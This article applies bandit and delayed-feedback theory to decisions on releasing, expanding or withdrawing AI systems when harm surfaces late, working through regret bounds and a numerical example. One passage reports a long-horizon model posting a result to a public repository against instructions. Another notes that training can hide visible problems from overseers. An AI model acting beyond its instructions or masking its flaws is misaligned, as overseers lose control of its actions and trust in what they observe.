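# When to release, expand or withdraw an AI system if harm is detected late: what sequential-decision models say

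## Release decisions as repeated choices with late feedback

An AI developer usually releases a system through a series of decisions. It offers the system to some users, watches what they do with it, and then decides whether to keep access as it is, widen it, release a replacement or withdraw the system. Sequential-decision models describe such series of choices mathematically. Each choice brings a gain or a loss and may also bring information that improves the next one. Doctors who run clinical trials and companies that choose which advertisement to show face problems of the same form.

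Some harms from AI systems, like some harms from medicines, are discovered long after the decision that caused them. Until then, the developer has to keep deciding whether to release, expand or withdraw the system without knowing about those harms. How much damage the delay does depends on how long it lasts, what the developer does in the meantime, and whether the risk stays the same until the harms are detected.

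### Learning from deployment

The case for releasing early is that developers can learn from a release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this strategy as iterative deployment. The company releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the findings to the next one. The argument assumes that AI progress is continuous, so that today's system is similar enough to tomorrow's for developers to learn from its failures. On that view, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In a 2025 interview, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was asked about misuse such as the development of bioweapons, according to Sherwood News. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him as accepting that the risks are real but believing that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn".

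A release can improve the next decision only if the harm appears before that decision must be made. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where the harm appeared in time. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. This did not reverse all the effects of the first release. The model had posted a result to a public code repository against instructions, and although OpenAI quickly closed the post, other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

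Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm did not show in time. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to expose the damage. The essay describes iterative design as trying something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, and argues that it fails when people cannot see what goes wrong. Slow harm is one cause. Another is training a system until its overseers stop noticing problems, which may remove the visible signs and leave some of the problems in place, so the delay has no definite end. One reader commented that fields differ by degree in how prompt and how good their feedback is, so iteration does not simply work or fail. This is a more useful starting point for a quantitative treatment because it allows the delay to vary.

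The delay also matters to an argument about the burden of proof. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to a company statement. He read it as setting up a standard under which people with concerns need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". If harm surfaces late, a release held to that standard continues throughout the delay, because the evidence is missing whether or not the system is harmful.

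### The bandit problem

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, known as arms, in which the decision maker sees only the result of the chosen option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. *Prudent-Banker* (2026), a paper on bandits with and without delays, notes that the classical theory often assumes immediate feedback, whereas a patient's outcome may appear long after the treatment.

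For an AI release, the arms are the levels of access the developer can choose: holding the system back, running a pilot (a release to a small share of users in order to learn) or releasing it to everyone. Withdrawal is a return to holding. The payoff is the benefit of the release minus the damage. A decision cycle is the time between one decision to hold, expand, replace or withdraw and the next. This unit fits the way companies work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a developer might collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and deploy it, and that the deployed model does not learn from its users between such updates. The detection lag, d, is the number of cycles between a deployment decision and the time the decision maker learns of its harm.

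The argument for shipping rests formally on the rule that only the chosen arm yields results, because under that rule a developer that holds its system back learns nothing about how it would behave in use. In practice, tests in secure environments give developers some information without a release, and a pilot gives some indication of what a full release would do. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) covers a version of the problem in which options are linked, as a pilot and a full release are, by shared underlying characteristics, so that feedback on one improves the estimates for others.

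In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) model decisions with delayed feedback as a repeated cycle. In each cycle the environment fixes an outcome, and the decision maker chooses an option without seeing it. The choice earns a payoff, which may stay hidden. Feedback on the choice arrives at the end of that cycle or a later one, marked with the date of the decision it belongs to. Feedback on a recent decision can arrive before feedback on an older one. Feedback that has not yet arrived is called outstanding, and the guarantees that Joulani and colleagues prove depend on the largest number of decisions with outstanding feedback at any one time. The date stamps are a generous assumption for AI, because a developer that learns of a harm in June may be unable to tell whether the March or the April version caused it.

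The usual measure of performance is regret, the payoff lost compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Write r(t, a) for the payoff that option a would bring in cycle t, a(t) for the option the decision maker picks in that cycle, and T for the horizon, the number of cycles over which payoffs count. Then

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ r(t, a) − Σₜ r(t, a(t)),

where both sums run from t = 1 to T. The first term is the total for somebody who knew in advance everything that would happen, picked the best single option and never changed it. The second is what the decision maker collected. If each option has a stable average payoff, expected regret takes a simpler form. Let Δ(a), the gap, be the average payoff lost per cycle by choosing a instead of the best option, and let N(a) be the number of cycles spent on a. Then

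E[R(T)] = Σₐ Δ(a) · E[N(a)].

Late feedback increases N(a) for a bad option, because the developer keeps choosing it for longer before discovering that it is bad. But regret only measures losses relative to the best available option, so it can be low despite heavy losses if every option did badly.

### Counting the lag in cycles

Suppose a harm takes 26 weeks to surface. A developer that makes a release decision every six weeks will make further decisions in weeks 6, 12, 18 and 24 before it learns of the harm, so its lag is about 4 cycles. A developer that decides every six months has a lag of 1 cycle, because the result of its first release arrives in time for its second decision. The delay is 26 weeks in both cases, and the damage over that period is also the same if both developers leave the same system running at the same scale.

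The difference between the two developers depends on how the faster one uses its extra decisions. If it widens access or swaps in a more capable system each time, it has taken four more steps after the first without feedback to inform them. If it changes neither, the short cycle does no harm and lets the developer respond within six weeks of the news, whenever that comes.

Nolan reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. Trager doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. When releases are more frequent, more of them happen before evidence about an earlier one arrives, but small changes keep that evidence relevant. If a developer releases more often and also makes larger changes, the evidence arrives just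 as many releases late and is less relevant to the current system.

Papers differ in where they start counting delay. Joulani and colleagues call the delay zero when a result arrives at the end of the same cycle, in time for the next decision. Under the definition above, that is a lag of one cycle.

### Stable and changing risks

In the stochastic setting, each option's results come from a fixed probability distribution. A system roughly fits this setting if it gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in ten thousand and its users ask the same sorts of question month after month. Evidence that arrives late is still useful because the distribution has not changed in the meantime.

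In the adversarial setting, results may follow any sequence, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst one. The theory makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, so there need not be an actual adversary. Fraudsters who change their methods as safeguards improve would fit this setting, and so would users who drift from homework to medical advice without intending harm. By the time a result arrives, the conditions that produced it may no longer hold. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to regret in the stochastic setting and multiplies it in the adversarial one.

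AI releases don't fit neatly into either the stochastic or the adversarial setting. The stochastic assumption seems fair for a single model version with a steady body of users. It is weaker across versions, and OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for future systems. The adversarial setting is too cautious for most developers, since it guards against sequences far more hostile than they will meet.

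### A running example

The numerical example below illustrates these quantities. Its values are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and do not estimate the risk of any actual system.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit per cycle at full release | 1 |
| h | Damage per cycle at full release if the system is harmful | 10 |
| μ | Probability, before any release, that the system is harmful | 0.2 |
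| T | Horizon, in decision cycles | 20 |
| d | Detection lag, in decision cycles | 4 |

With six-week cycles, the horizon is 120 weeks, a little over two years, and the lag is 24 weeks. The system is either harmful or harmless for the whole period. Full release is worth 1 per cycle if the system is harmless and 1 − 10 = −9 if it is harmful, while holding is worth 0. A developer that assigns a probability of 0.2 to harm expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1 per cycle from full release, so it would hold if it had to make a single choice for the whole period.

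A planner who could learn whether the system was harmful before deciding would release it only if it was harmless. Before learning the answer, the planner could expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 per cycle, or 16 over the horizon, compared with 0 from never releasing it. The difference is the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before. This is the limiting case, where the result arrives immediately and getting it causes no loss. A developer that must release the system to find out, and then wait four cycles for the answer, can get only part of that gain.

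Each cycle of full release loses 9 relative to holding if the system is harmful, while each cycle of holding loses 1 relative to full release if it is harmless. Suppose a developer releases to everyone at the start and withdraws if harm comes to light, which would happen in time for the fifth decision. Its regret is 4 × 9 = 36 if the system is harmful and zero if it is harmless. A developer that never releases has a regret of 20 if the system is harmless and zero if it is harmful.

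Two of the example's simplifications are doubtful. The first is the value of 0 for holding. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that withholding a model from the public while the company uses it internally does harm: society has less chance to understand and react to the technology, fewer people have access to its capabilities, and outside safety researchers lack the better tools. The essay also grants that delay helps limit misuse in the near term. If the value of holding in the example were below −1 per cycle, permanent, blind release would be better than permanent holding. The second simplification is that withdrawal ends the damage at once, which the copied method in OpenAI's own case contradicts. In Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model of beta tests, the value of a test likewise depends on deployment being reversible.

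Evidence on how much late feedback worsens decisions comes from proofs, solved models, experiments and incident records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar mixture for AI risk in general, with robust data on some harms and only modelling, laboratory studies and theory on others. A proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but it often gives only an upper bound on regret. Joulani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matching lower bound for bandits, so their result alone cannot show that the added regret is unavoidable. A model solved for its optimum gives a specific policy, such as how large a pilot to run, and shows how that policy changes with h or μ, but the策 policy is only as reliable as the values put into the model. An experiment, which may be a simulation, shows how one method performs under one pattern of delay. It can reveal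 that a proof's upper bound is far too high for that case, though other cases may differ. Incident records contain real lags, which the other three kinds of evidence can only assume or imitate. They are also a biased sample, because a harm is recorded only after somebody notices it, so the harms that take longest to notice are the most likely to be missing.

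## Proofs for stable risks: each cycle of lag adds a fixed cost

If a system's risk stays the same while evidence about it is on the way, late feedback makes a developer repeat a mistake only a limited number of times. Joulani and colleagues turned this idea into a bound. They start from any method of choosing among options that works when results arrive at once, wrap it in a procedure for late results, and prove that the combination satisfies

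E[R(T)] ≤ E[R₀(T)] + Σₐ Δ(a) · E[G(a)].

Here R₀(T) is the regret of the original method without delay, and G(a) is the largest number of results outstanding for option a at any time. If every result arrives within a fixed number of cycles, G(a) cannot exceed that number.

### Why the penalty is an addition

The procedure keeps a queue of unused results for each option. When the original method selects an option, the procedure gives it a result from that option's queue if there is one, and the method makes its next selection without any real time passing. If the queue is empty, the developer has to actually choose that option, and keep choosing it until a result for it arrives.

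The original method therefore runs as if there were no delay. A result it receives may come from an earlier cycle, but this makes no difference in the stochastic setting. The only waste is the real choices that the method did not need. For each option, the number of these is at most the largest number of results outstanding at any one time.

Joulani and colleagues also give a simpler method, Delayed-UCB1, which needs no queues. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of an option's average payoff. In cycle t, the method takes the average of the s results that have arrived for an option, adds √(2 ln t / s), and chooses the option with the highest total. The added term is large when s is small, so an option with few results gets the benefit of the doubt. The one change from the standard method is that s counts the results that have arrived and ignores choices still awaiting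 a result. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is

E[R(T)] ≤ Σₐ [8 ln T / Δ(a) + 3.5 Δ(a)] + Σₐ Δ(a) · E[G(a)],

where the first sum covers only the options that are worse than the best.

Suppose ten results are enough to show that an option is bad, and three more are always outstanding. When the tenth result arrives, the developer has chosen the option thirteen times instead of ten. It then drops the option, so the delay adds three bad choices whether the horizon is 20 cycles or 2,000. The ln T term grows with the horizon, but it would be there without any delay because the developer would still have to tell options apart using noisy results. If delays are random and have no upper limit, the largest backlog of outstanding results also grows with the horizon, though far more slowly than the horizon itself.

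Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, proved the lower bound that Joulani and colleagues lacked. Before the first results arrive, there is no data to tell the options apart. Any method that performs reasonably across all problems must therefore lose at least half the average gap for every cycle of delay on some of them, in addition to what it ordinarily loses while learning.

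### Four blind cycles

In the running example, a developer that releases at the start makes four decisions blind. Over those four cycles, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 × 4 = 7.2 under full release and 0.8 × 1 × 4 = 3.2 under holding (own arithmetic, like the example's other figures). Mixtures of the two fall in between, so every policy has an expected loss of at least 3.2 over the blind cycles. Each further blind cycle adds 1.8 under full release or 0.8 under holding.

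Holding looks cheaper, but on its own it teaches the developer nothing. After four cycles of holding, the probability of harm is still 0.2 and the four blind cycles of release still lie ahead, so a developer that waits and then releases loses 3.2 + 7.2 = 10.4. Holding for all 20 cycles loses 16. A developer that releases immediately and withdraws if harm appears loses 7.2, and would lose the same 7.2 over 40 cycles, whereas never releasing would then lose 32. That advantage depends on the lag: at nine cycles, immediate release loses 16.2 and permanent holding becomes slightly better over the original horizon. (A pilot, which the optimal stopping models treat, may do better than either.)

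Lateness accounts for 5.4 of the 7.2 expected loss, because it adds three blind cycles. A developer whose results came in at the end of each cycle would still need one cycle of release to find out, at an expected loss of 1.8.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, call the loss from delay in such problems "negligible", which is probably true for an advertiser that makes hundreds of thousands of choices. In the running example, though, the loss of 7.2 is 45% of the 16 that a fully informed planner could expect to gain. The bound for Delayed-UCB1 is also of little use over only 20 cycles. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it allows a regret of about 32 if the system is harmful, but the most a developer could lose is 18. For a few dozen release decisions, the theorems show how the loss grows with the lag but don't give a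 usable estimate of its size.

### Several versions at once

When a developer is comparing several candidate versions, delay makes the choice of method matter more. Delayed-UCB1 always picks the option that currently looks most promising, so it may keep picking the same one for the whole lag before the estimate changes. This can happen once for each option. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that with K options and a fixed lag of d, the resulting loss can be as large as K × d, up to a constant factor.

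An older method, successive elimination, adds the lag only once. It gives every remaining option the same number of turns and drops an option when the evidence shows that it is worse than another. The developer tries the other options while waiting for results on one. With a lag of d cycles, collecting m results on each of K options takes about Km + d cycles, while UCB may need K(m + d). For five versions, ten results each and a lag of four, that is 54 cycles compared with 70 (own arithmetic). In a simulation by Lancewicki and colleagues with 20 options, UCB did better when there was no delay, and successive elimination overtook it at a delay of around 200 rounds.

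### When a few results take very long

The mean is a poor summary of a lag with a long tail. Suppose nine harms in ten take 4 cycles to surface and the tenth takes 100. The mean lag is 13.6 cycles, even though 90% of the evidence arrives within 4. If the tenth harm never surfaces, the mean is infinite.

Lancewicki and colleagues replaced the mean with a quantile. Write d(q) for the time by which a share q of results has arrived. Up to constant factors, regret under successive elimination is at most

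R₀(T)/q + d(q),

for whichever q makes the total smallest, and here R₀(T) is the best regret achievable without delay. The reasoning is easiest to follow for the median. Imagine a developer that learns only from the half of its choices whose results arrive by the median time, and in the remaining cycles repeats its latest choice. It loses about as much in the second half as in the first, so its regret roughly doubles, but it never waits longer than the median. In the example with the slow tenth, setting q at 0.9 cuts the delay term from 13.6 to 4 and raises the cost of learning by about 11% (own arithmetic). The developer does not need to know the distribution of delays or pick q itself. The price of dividing by q is also unavoidable, up to constants, since Lancewicki and colleagues construct problems in which a share 1 − q of the results never arrives and every method has to pay it.

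A similar trade holds when options share underlying characteristics. With n such characteristics, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* proves a bound proportional to

√(nT ln(KT)/q) + d(q),

where d(q) belongs to the option with the slowest feedback. Dividing by q inside the square root means that ignoring the slower half of the results raises the first term by about 41%. The second term does not depend on n, and this is recent. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited*, had a penalty of n^1.5 times the mean delay, which was itself a large improvement because earlier penalties grew with the horizon. With nine characteristics, theirs would be 27 times the mean delay (own arithmetic).

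These quantile bounds all assume that a result's payoff is unrelated to how long it takes to arrive. If so, the missing results resemble those already in, so a developer can safely ignore them. This is often the least believable assumption for harm from a released system.

### Benefits at once, harm later

A user who saves an hour with an AI system notices the same day, while harm to that user may take months to appear. If benefits in the running example appear immediately and damage appears four cycles later, the developer of a harmful system records a gain of 1 in each of the first four cycles. The recorded total is then +4, when the true total is −36 (own arithmetic).

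Lancewicki and colleagues analyse delays that depend on the payoff. If good results arrive sooner than bad ones, the average of the results received so far is too high. The bias can also be upward for some options and downward for others, which makes the best option look worse than an inferior one while a sizeable share of results is missing. Releasing to more users does not correct this, because the additional results have the same bias.

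Their remedy is to calculate two estimates for every option, one assuming that each missing result has the best possible payoff and the other assuming the worst. The developer drops an option only if its optimistic estimate is below another option's pessimistic one. The resulting bound is again a loss from learning plus a delay term, but it can no longer use whichever quantile is most favourable. The delay term is proportional to d(1 − Δ/4), where Δ is the smallest gap, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, d(1 − Δ/4) is the time by which 95% of results are in for a gap of 0.2, and 99% for a gap of 0.04. A lower bound for two options uses the quantile 1 − 2Δ, or 60% for the gap of 0.2, so the exact requirement remains open. In both bounds, the quantile approaches 100% as the gap shrinks, so the delay term increasingly depends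 on the slowest results.

In a simulation with three options over 60,000 rounds, the good results of the best option and the bad results of the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. Ordinary UCB chose the inferior options at the start and never made up the loss. Ordinary successive elimination did even worse because it permanently discarded the best option, so its regret kept growing in proportion to the horizon. The method with two estimates beat UCB. The delay pattern was extreme and chosen to mislead, but it shows that a method with a good guarantee under harmless delays can fail permanently when the delay depends on the result.

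The remedy protects the developer's conclusions better than it protects users, because it keeps every surviving option in use, including the harmful one, as long as missing results could still change the ranking. It also assumes the worst possible value for each missing result, and a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of harm may not know that value.

This case is harder when the options share characteristics. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* shows that when delay depends on payoff, the penalty is about √n times the largest mean delay, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The method used to prove the bound fixes which choices will count as evidence before any of their results arrive. It then waits for nearly all the results and fills in the missing ones with the values least favourable to the comparison being made. A missing pilot result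 can push the estimates for different levels of access in different directions, so a single pessimistic estimate won't work for all of them.

### What silence can tell a developer

*Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a special case in which the wait is informative because the delay is itself the payoff. When a sender routes data through a network, for example, the payoff is the time until a reply comes back, and shorter times are better. If no reply has come after five rounds, the sender already knows that the delay is at least five rounds.

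Up to constants, the delay then adds no more than the mean delay of the best option, however slow the others are. If the best route takes 2 rounds and the worst takes 50, the sender can begin to abandon the slow routes after about 2 rounds. If a long delay is good, as when a website wants visitors to stay, the penalty rises to the second-longest mean delay, because the two best pages look identical until visitors start to leave one of them.

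The advantage disappears when options share characteristics. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) sets each delay equal to the loss multiplied by a maximum delay, D. In this setting, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* proves that a penalty proportional to D is unavoidable, even if feedback on the best option arrives instantly. A developer that learns about one option by testing others can't tell whether missing feedback indicates a high loss for the option it cares about or for the ones it tested.

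Few AI harms fit this model closely, but it exposes an assumption in the others. The method with two estimates requires a count of the missing results. An AI developer usually sees the benefit of a use and then hears nothing more, so it cannot tell a use that will lead to a complaint in six months from one that never will. Lancewicki and colleagues cite work by Vernade and others on the case where a payoff of zero looks the same as a result still to come, but that work assumes the distribution of delays is fully known. A developer that treats a lack of complaints as proof of safety is in a worse position than any of these bounds describe.

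### Results that arrive summed and unlabelled

Pike-Burke and colleagues drop the date stamps that Joulani and colleagues relied on. In each round, the decision maker sees only the sum of the payoffs that arrive, with no record of which earlier choices produced them.

The method switches between options rarely. If a developer keeps one option in place for much longer than the mean lag, most of the results that arrive in that time come from that option. The method runs each remaining option for a long stretch, compares their average results, and drops any option that trails the leader by more than a set tolerance. It then halves the tolerance and repeats. If no delay exceeds a known maximum and every stretch is longer than that maximum, each sum contains results from at most two options.

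With K options, and knowing only the mean lag, the method's regret is at most proportional to

√(KT ln K) + K · (mean lag) · ln T.

The penalty is still additive, but the delay term is multiplied by ln T. This factor disappears if the maximum delay is known and sufficiently small. It also disappears if the variance is known, but the variance then adds a separate term to the regret.

Pike-Burke and colleagues also simulated 250,000 rounds of choosing between two options that succeeded 50% and 60% of the time. They raised the mean delay to 100 rounds while keeping its variance parameter fixed, and compared each method's regret with its own regret at the lowest delay. Regret rose to 1.05 times its starting level for the labelled queue method. Of the two versions without labels, the one that used the variance rose to 1.2 times and the one that used only the mean rose to 4 times. All three increases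 were linear in the mean delay, as the proofs predict. These ratios do not carry over to release decisions, because 100 rounds is 0.04% of the simulation's horizon, while four cycles are 20% of the running example's.

To use this method, a developer would have to know the mean lag in advance, which is unlikely for a harm nobody has seen before. It would also have to leave each version in place for longer than the lag. With a lag of 26 weeks and a new version every six weeks, reports from about four or five versions would arrive mixed together, and the method could not separate them.

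### How few decision points are enough

Longer stretches mean fewer decisions, and the theory of batched bandits measures how much a developer loses by deciding rarely. In a batched problem, the decision maker divides the horizon into M batches and can change its plan only between them, after seeing all results so far. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) studies the two-option case, motivated by clinical trials in which doctors treat a group of patients together and then design the next stage. Here T is the number of individual patients or users, and M is the number of decisions.

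*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the results to any number of options. The method divides each batch except the last equally among the remaining options, drops those that are clearly worse when the batch ends, and uses the whole last batch for the apparent best. With the least favourable gaps, regret grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million users, this gives the following scale, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of options (own arithmetic).

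| Batches (M) | Power of T | Scale of regret, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.571 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.533 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.516 | about 1,250 |
| A decision after every user | 0.5 | 1,000 |

Most of the gain comes from the second batch, and batches after the fourth add little. In general, the number of batches needed grows only as log log T. Gao and colleagues also prove that adapting batch sizes to earlier results brings essentially no improvement over a good schedule fixed in advance.

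When the options differ by a clear gap, a developer needs more batches, about ln T for T users, or 14 for a million. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that once the number of batches reaches a constant multiple of ln T, switching to a decision after every user improves regret by at most a constant factor. The schedule for this case multiplies the running total of users by the same number each time. With three batches and a million users, the stages end at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 users, much like a phased release.

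In a batched problem, the decision maker has every result from a batch before it decides again. With a lag of several cycles, the developer decides while results are still outstanding, and deciding more often doesn't make them arrive sooner. So for a stable risk and a lag of 26 weeks, a developer that decides every 26 weeks learns only a little less than one that decides every six weeks, provided that it enlarges each stage in the right proportion.

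The batched model understates the losses from slow decisions because it counts users, not weeks. It assigns no loss to holding a system back while results come in, whereas in the running example this loses 0.8 per cycle. Slow decisions also delay the response to bad news. If evidence of harm arrives the day after a decision, a developer on a fixed 26-week cycle leaves the system in use for almost another half-year.

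## Proofs for changing risks: late feedback goes out of date

The additive penalty for stable risks depends on old results staying valid. If the users, their misuse of the system or the model itself changes before results arrive, some of them will be out of date. Proofs for the adversarial setting cover the worst case, in which a developer can still learn from late feedback but the loss from delay keeps growing with the horizon.

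### Separate learners in rotation

In *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) studied a decision maker who sees each result a fixed number of steps late. They divided the decisions among several independent learners. For example, four committees could take turns deciding on access to a system, each looking only at the results of its own decisions. If results arrive four cycles late, the committee that decides in cycle 1 gets the result just in time for its next decision, in cycle 5. The same holds for the other three, so each committee has the results of all its earlier decisions whenever it decides.

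Write τ for the delay counted from the next decision, so that τ = d − 1 and the rotation needs τ + 1 learners. Suppose a method without delay has a regret of at most f(T) over T cycles. Each learner in the rotation makes T/(τ + 1) decisions, so its regret is at most f(T/(τ + 1)) compared with the best fixed choice for its own cycles. Adding up all the learners gives

R(T) ≤ (τ + 1) · f(T/(τ + 1)).

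The sum also bounds regret against the single best choice for the whole horizon, because using one choice for every committee cannot do better than using each committee's own best choice. If f(T) = √T, the bound becomes √((τ + 1)T). Over 20 cycles, four committees with five decisions each have a combined bound of 4 × √5 ≈ 8.9, compared with √20 ≈ 4.5 without delay (own arithmetic). The bound doubles because each committee has to learn separately.

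Joulani and colleagues extended the rotation to varying delays and to bandit problems. Their procedure, BOLD (Black-box Online Learning under Delayed feedback), keeps a pool of learners. For each decision, it uses a learner that is not waiting for a result, and it creates a new one only if all the existing learners are waiting. The number of learners therefore never exceeds the largest number of outstanding results plus one, and this number replaces τ + 1 in the bound. Some learners may make more decisions than others, but the bound still holds because f flattens out as the number of decisions grows, which makes an equal split the worst case. The proof requires that a result's delay does not depend on the option chosen. A full release may reveal a rare harm sooner than a pilot would, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

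### A better rate when options are few

If the decision maker eventually learns what every option would have brought (full information), no method can do better than the rotation in the worst case. In that case, the options' outcomes stay the same within each block of τ + 1 cycles and change only between blocks. The decision maker gets no feedback on a block until it is over, so each block amounts to a single decision with τ + 1 times the usual stakes.

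That argument fails for bandits, as Joulani and colleagues noted. A decision maker who sees only the chosen option's result can use a block to try several options, and so learns more from it than from a single decision. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, showed that a better bound is possible. With K options, the rotation gives √((τ + 1)KT), but the best achievable rate is

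√((K + τ)T),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can do better than this.

The improvement comes from using one learner instead of several. The learner runs Exp3, a standard method for adversarial bandits, which gives each option a weight and draws options at random with probabilities based on those weights. When an option incurs a loss, Exp3 reduces its weight, and reduces it more if the option was unlikely to be drawn. When results are delayed, the learner makes each update when the result arrives, but by then the probabilities may have changed a lot since the decision. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that if the updates are small enough, no option's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/τ per cycle. Over a delay of τ cycles, that is at most a factor of about 2.7, so the learner that receives the result is still similar to the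 one that made the decision.

With three levels of access (holding, a pilot and full release) and the running example's lag of four cycles, which counts as a delay of three, the rotation doubles the regret rate and the sharper bound multiplies it by √(6/3), or about 1.4. If the delay is one cycle longer, the factors are 2.2 and 1.5 (own arithmetic). These are ratios of worst-case rates, and the rates themselves are not very informative over a short horizon. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the sharper expression is about 11 at 20 cycles, before any constants, when the largest possible regret is 20. In practice, a company is also unlikely to draw lots each cycle to decide whether to withdraw its product, though it could more easily assign different users to different levels of access at random.

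Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues were mainly interested in several decision makers who face the same problem and share their results. This resembles a group of AI developers exchanging incident reports, if the same decision would have the same consequences for each of them. For N participants who can all see one another's results, the average regret of each is at most proportional to

√((τ + 1 + K/N) · T ln K).

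Sharing reduces the part of the regret that comes from having many options to try, but not the part that comes from delay. With three options and five developers, the bound is 37% lower than for one developer if there is no delay, and 19% lower if the delay is three cycles (own arithmetic).

### Why a square root can cost more than a straight line

Delays usually vary, and a bound based on the longest one would let a single slow result set the price for all the others. Later work replaced the fixed delay with the total delay, D, which is the sum of the delays of all the results. The best adversarial rate is then

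√(KT) + √D.

If every delay equals τ, then D = τT and this rate matches the earlier one up to a constant. The delay term is now added separately, as it is for stable risks, so the contrast between additive and multiplicative delay penalties is less sharp than the early results suggested.

The remaining difference is in how the penalty grows. For a stable risk, it is proportional to the delay τ and does not depend on the horizon T, whereas the adversarial penalty is proportional to √(τT). A fourfold increase in delay therefore quadruples the stable penalty but only doubles the adversarial one. However, √(τT) is larger than τ whenever the horizon is longer than the delay. With a delay of three cycles, √(τT) is 7.7 over 20 cycles and 77 over 2,000, while τ stays at 3 (own arithmetic, leaving out constants and gaps). The horizon matters in the adversarial case because the risk can change at any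 time and the latest results, which might have shown a change, are always missing, whereas a developer facing a stable risk lacks the results it needs only at the beginning. The average adversarial penalty per cycle still falls, from 0.39 to 0.04 in this example, so late feedback does not prevent learning.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, point out that the √D term can be refined by ignoring some results, leaving their delays out of D and adding at most 1 to the delay term for each. Suppose 10 results out of 2,000 never arrive and the rest have a delay of three cycles. Counting each missing result as a delay of 2,000 makes the delay term about 161, while ignoring the ten makes it about 87 (own arithmetic). This keeps a few endless delays from inflating the bound, as quantiles do for stable risks.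 It protects users less, because the bound caps the payoff lost in each cycle, and a harm that never surfaces may be much larger than an ordinary one.

### When the developer does not know which kind of risk it faces

A developer rarely knows in advance whether a risk will stay the same. An algorithm that assumes a stable risk loses its guarantee if the risk changes, while one designed for the worst possible sequence has a much larger regret bound than a stable risk would require. Schlisselberg and colleagues built a single algorithm whose regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in both settings.

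The algorithm starts by treating the risk as stable and uses successive elimination, but it still tries the eliminated options occasionally. Without these trials, the decision maker would never find out if an eliminated option became the best one. If the new results match the old ones, the algorithm halves the rate of trials. If an eliminated option now looks much better than it did, the algorithm doubles the rate, and after enough such results it switches permanently to a method for the adversarial setting. It also switches if the total loss so far is greater than a stable risk could plausibly produce.

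If the risk is in fact stable, the delay term here is about the largest number of outstanding results multiplied by the average gap between the options and the best one. Joulani and colleagues' bound adds a separate delay term for each option, so with K options the delay term here is smaller than their total by a factor of about K.

The check on total loss has an alarm threshold of 272√(KT ln T), plus a term for delay. With three options (K = 3), this exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon T passes about three million rounds (own arithmetic). An advertiser may run that many rounds, but a developer making release decisions will not. The algorithm also checks only results that have arrived, so it cannot detect a change until the delayed feedback comes in. The useful part for a developer is the practice of retesting rejected options at a low rate.

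Access can also vary continuously, such as any share of users from 0 to 100%. Liu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, cover this case, assuming that nearby options have similar payoffs. For both stable and adversarial payoffs, they prove a bound equal to the usual regret without delay plus a term of order √D. Only the adversarial version requires knowing D in advance, along with a measure of how many options are nearly as good as the best, and a developer is unlikely to know either. Yang, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Online Nonsubmodular Optimization with Delayed Feedback in the Bandit Setting*, similarly separate the delay from the rest of the regret when the decision maker chooses a set of items together. In their bound, a delay of up to about the cube root of the horizon leaves the overall rate unchanged.

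### A benchmark that changes with the risk

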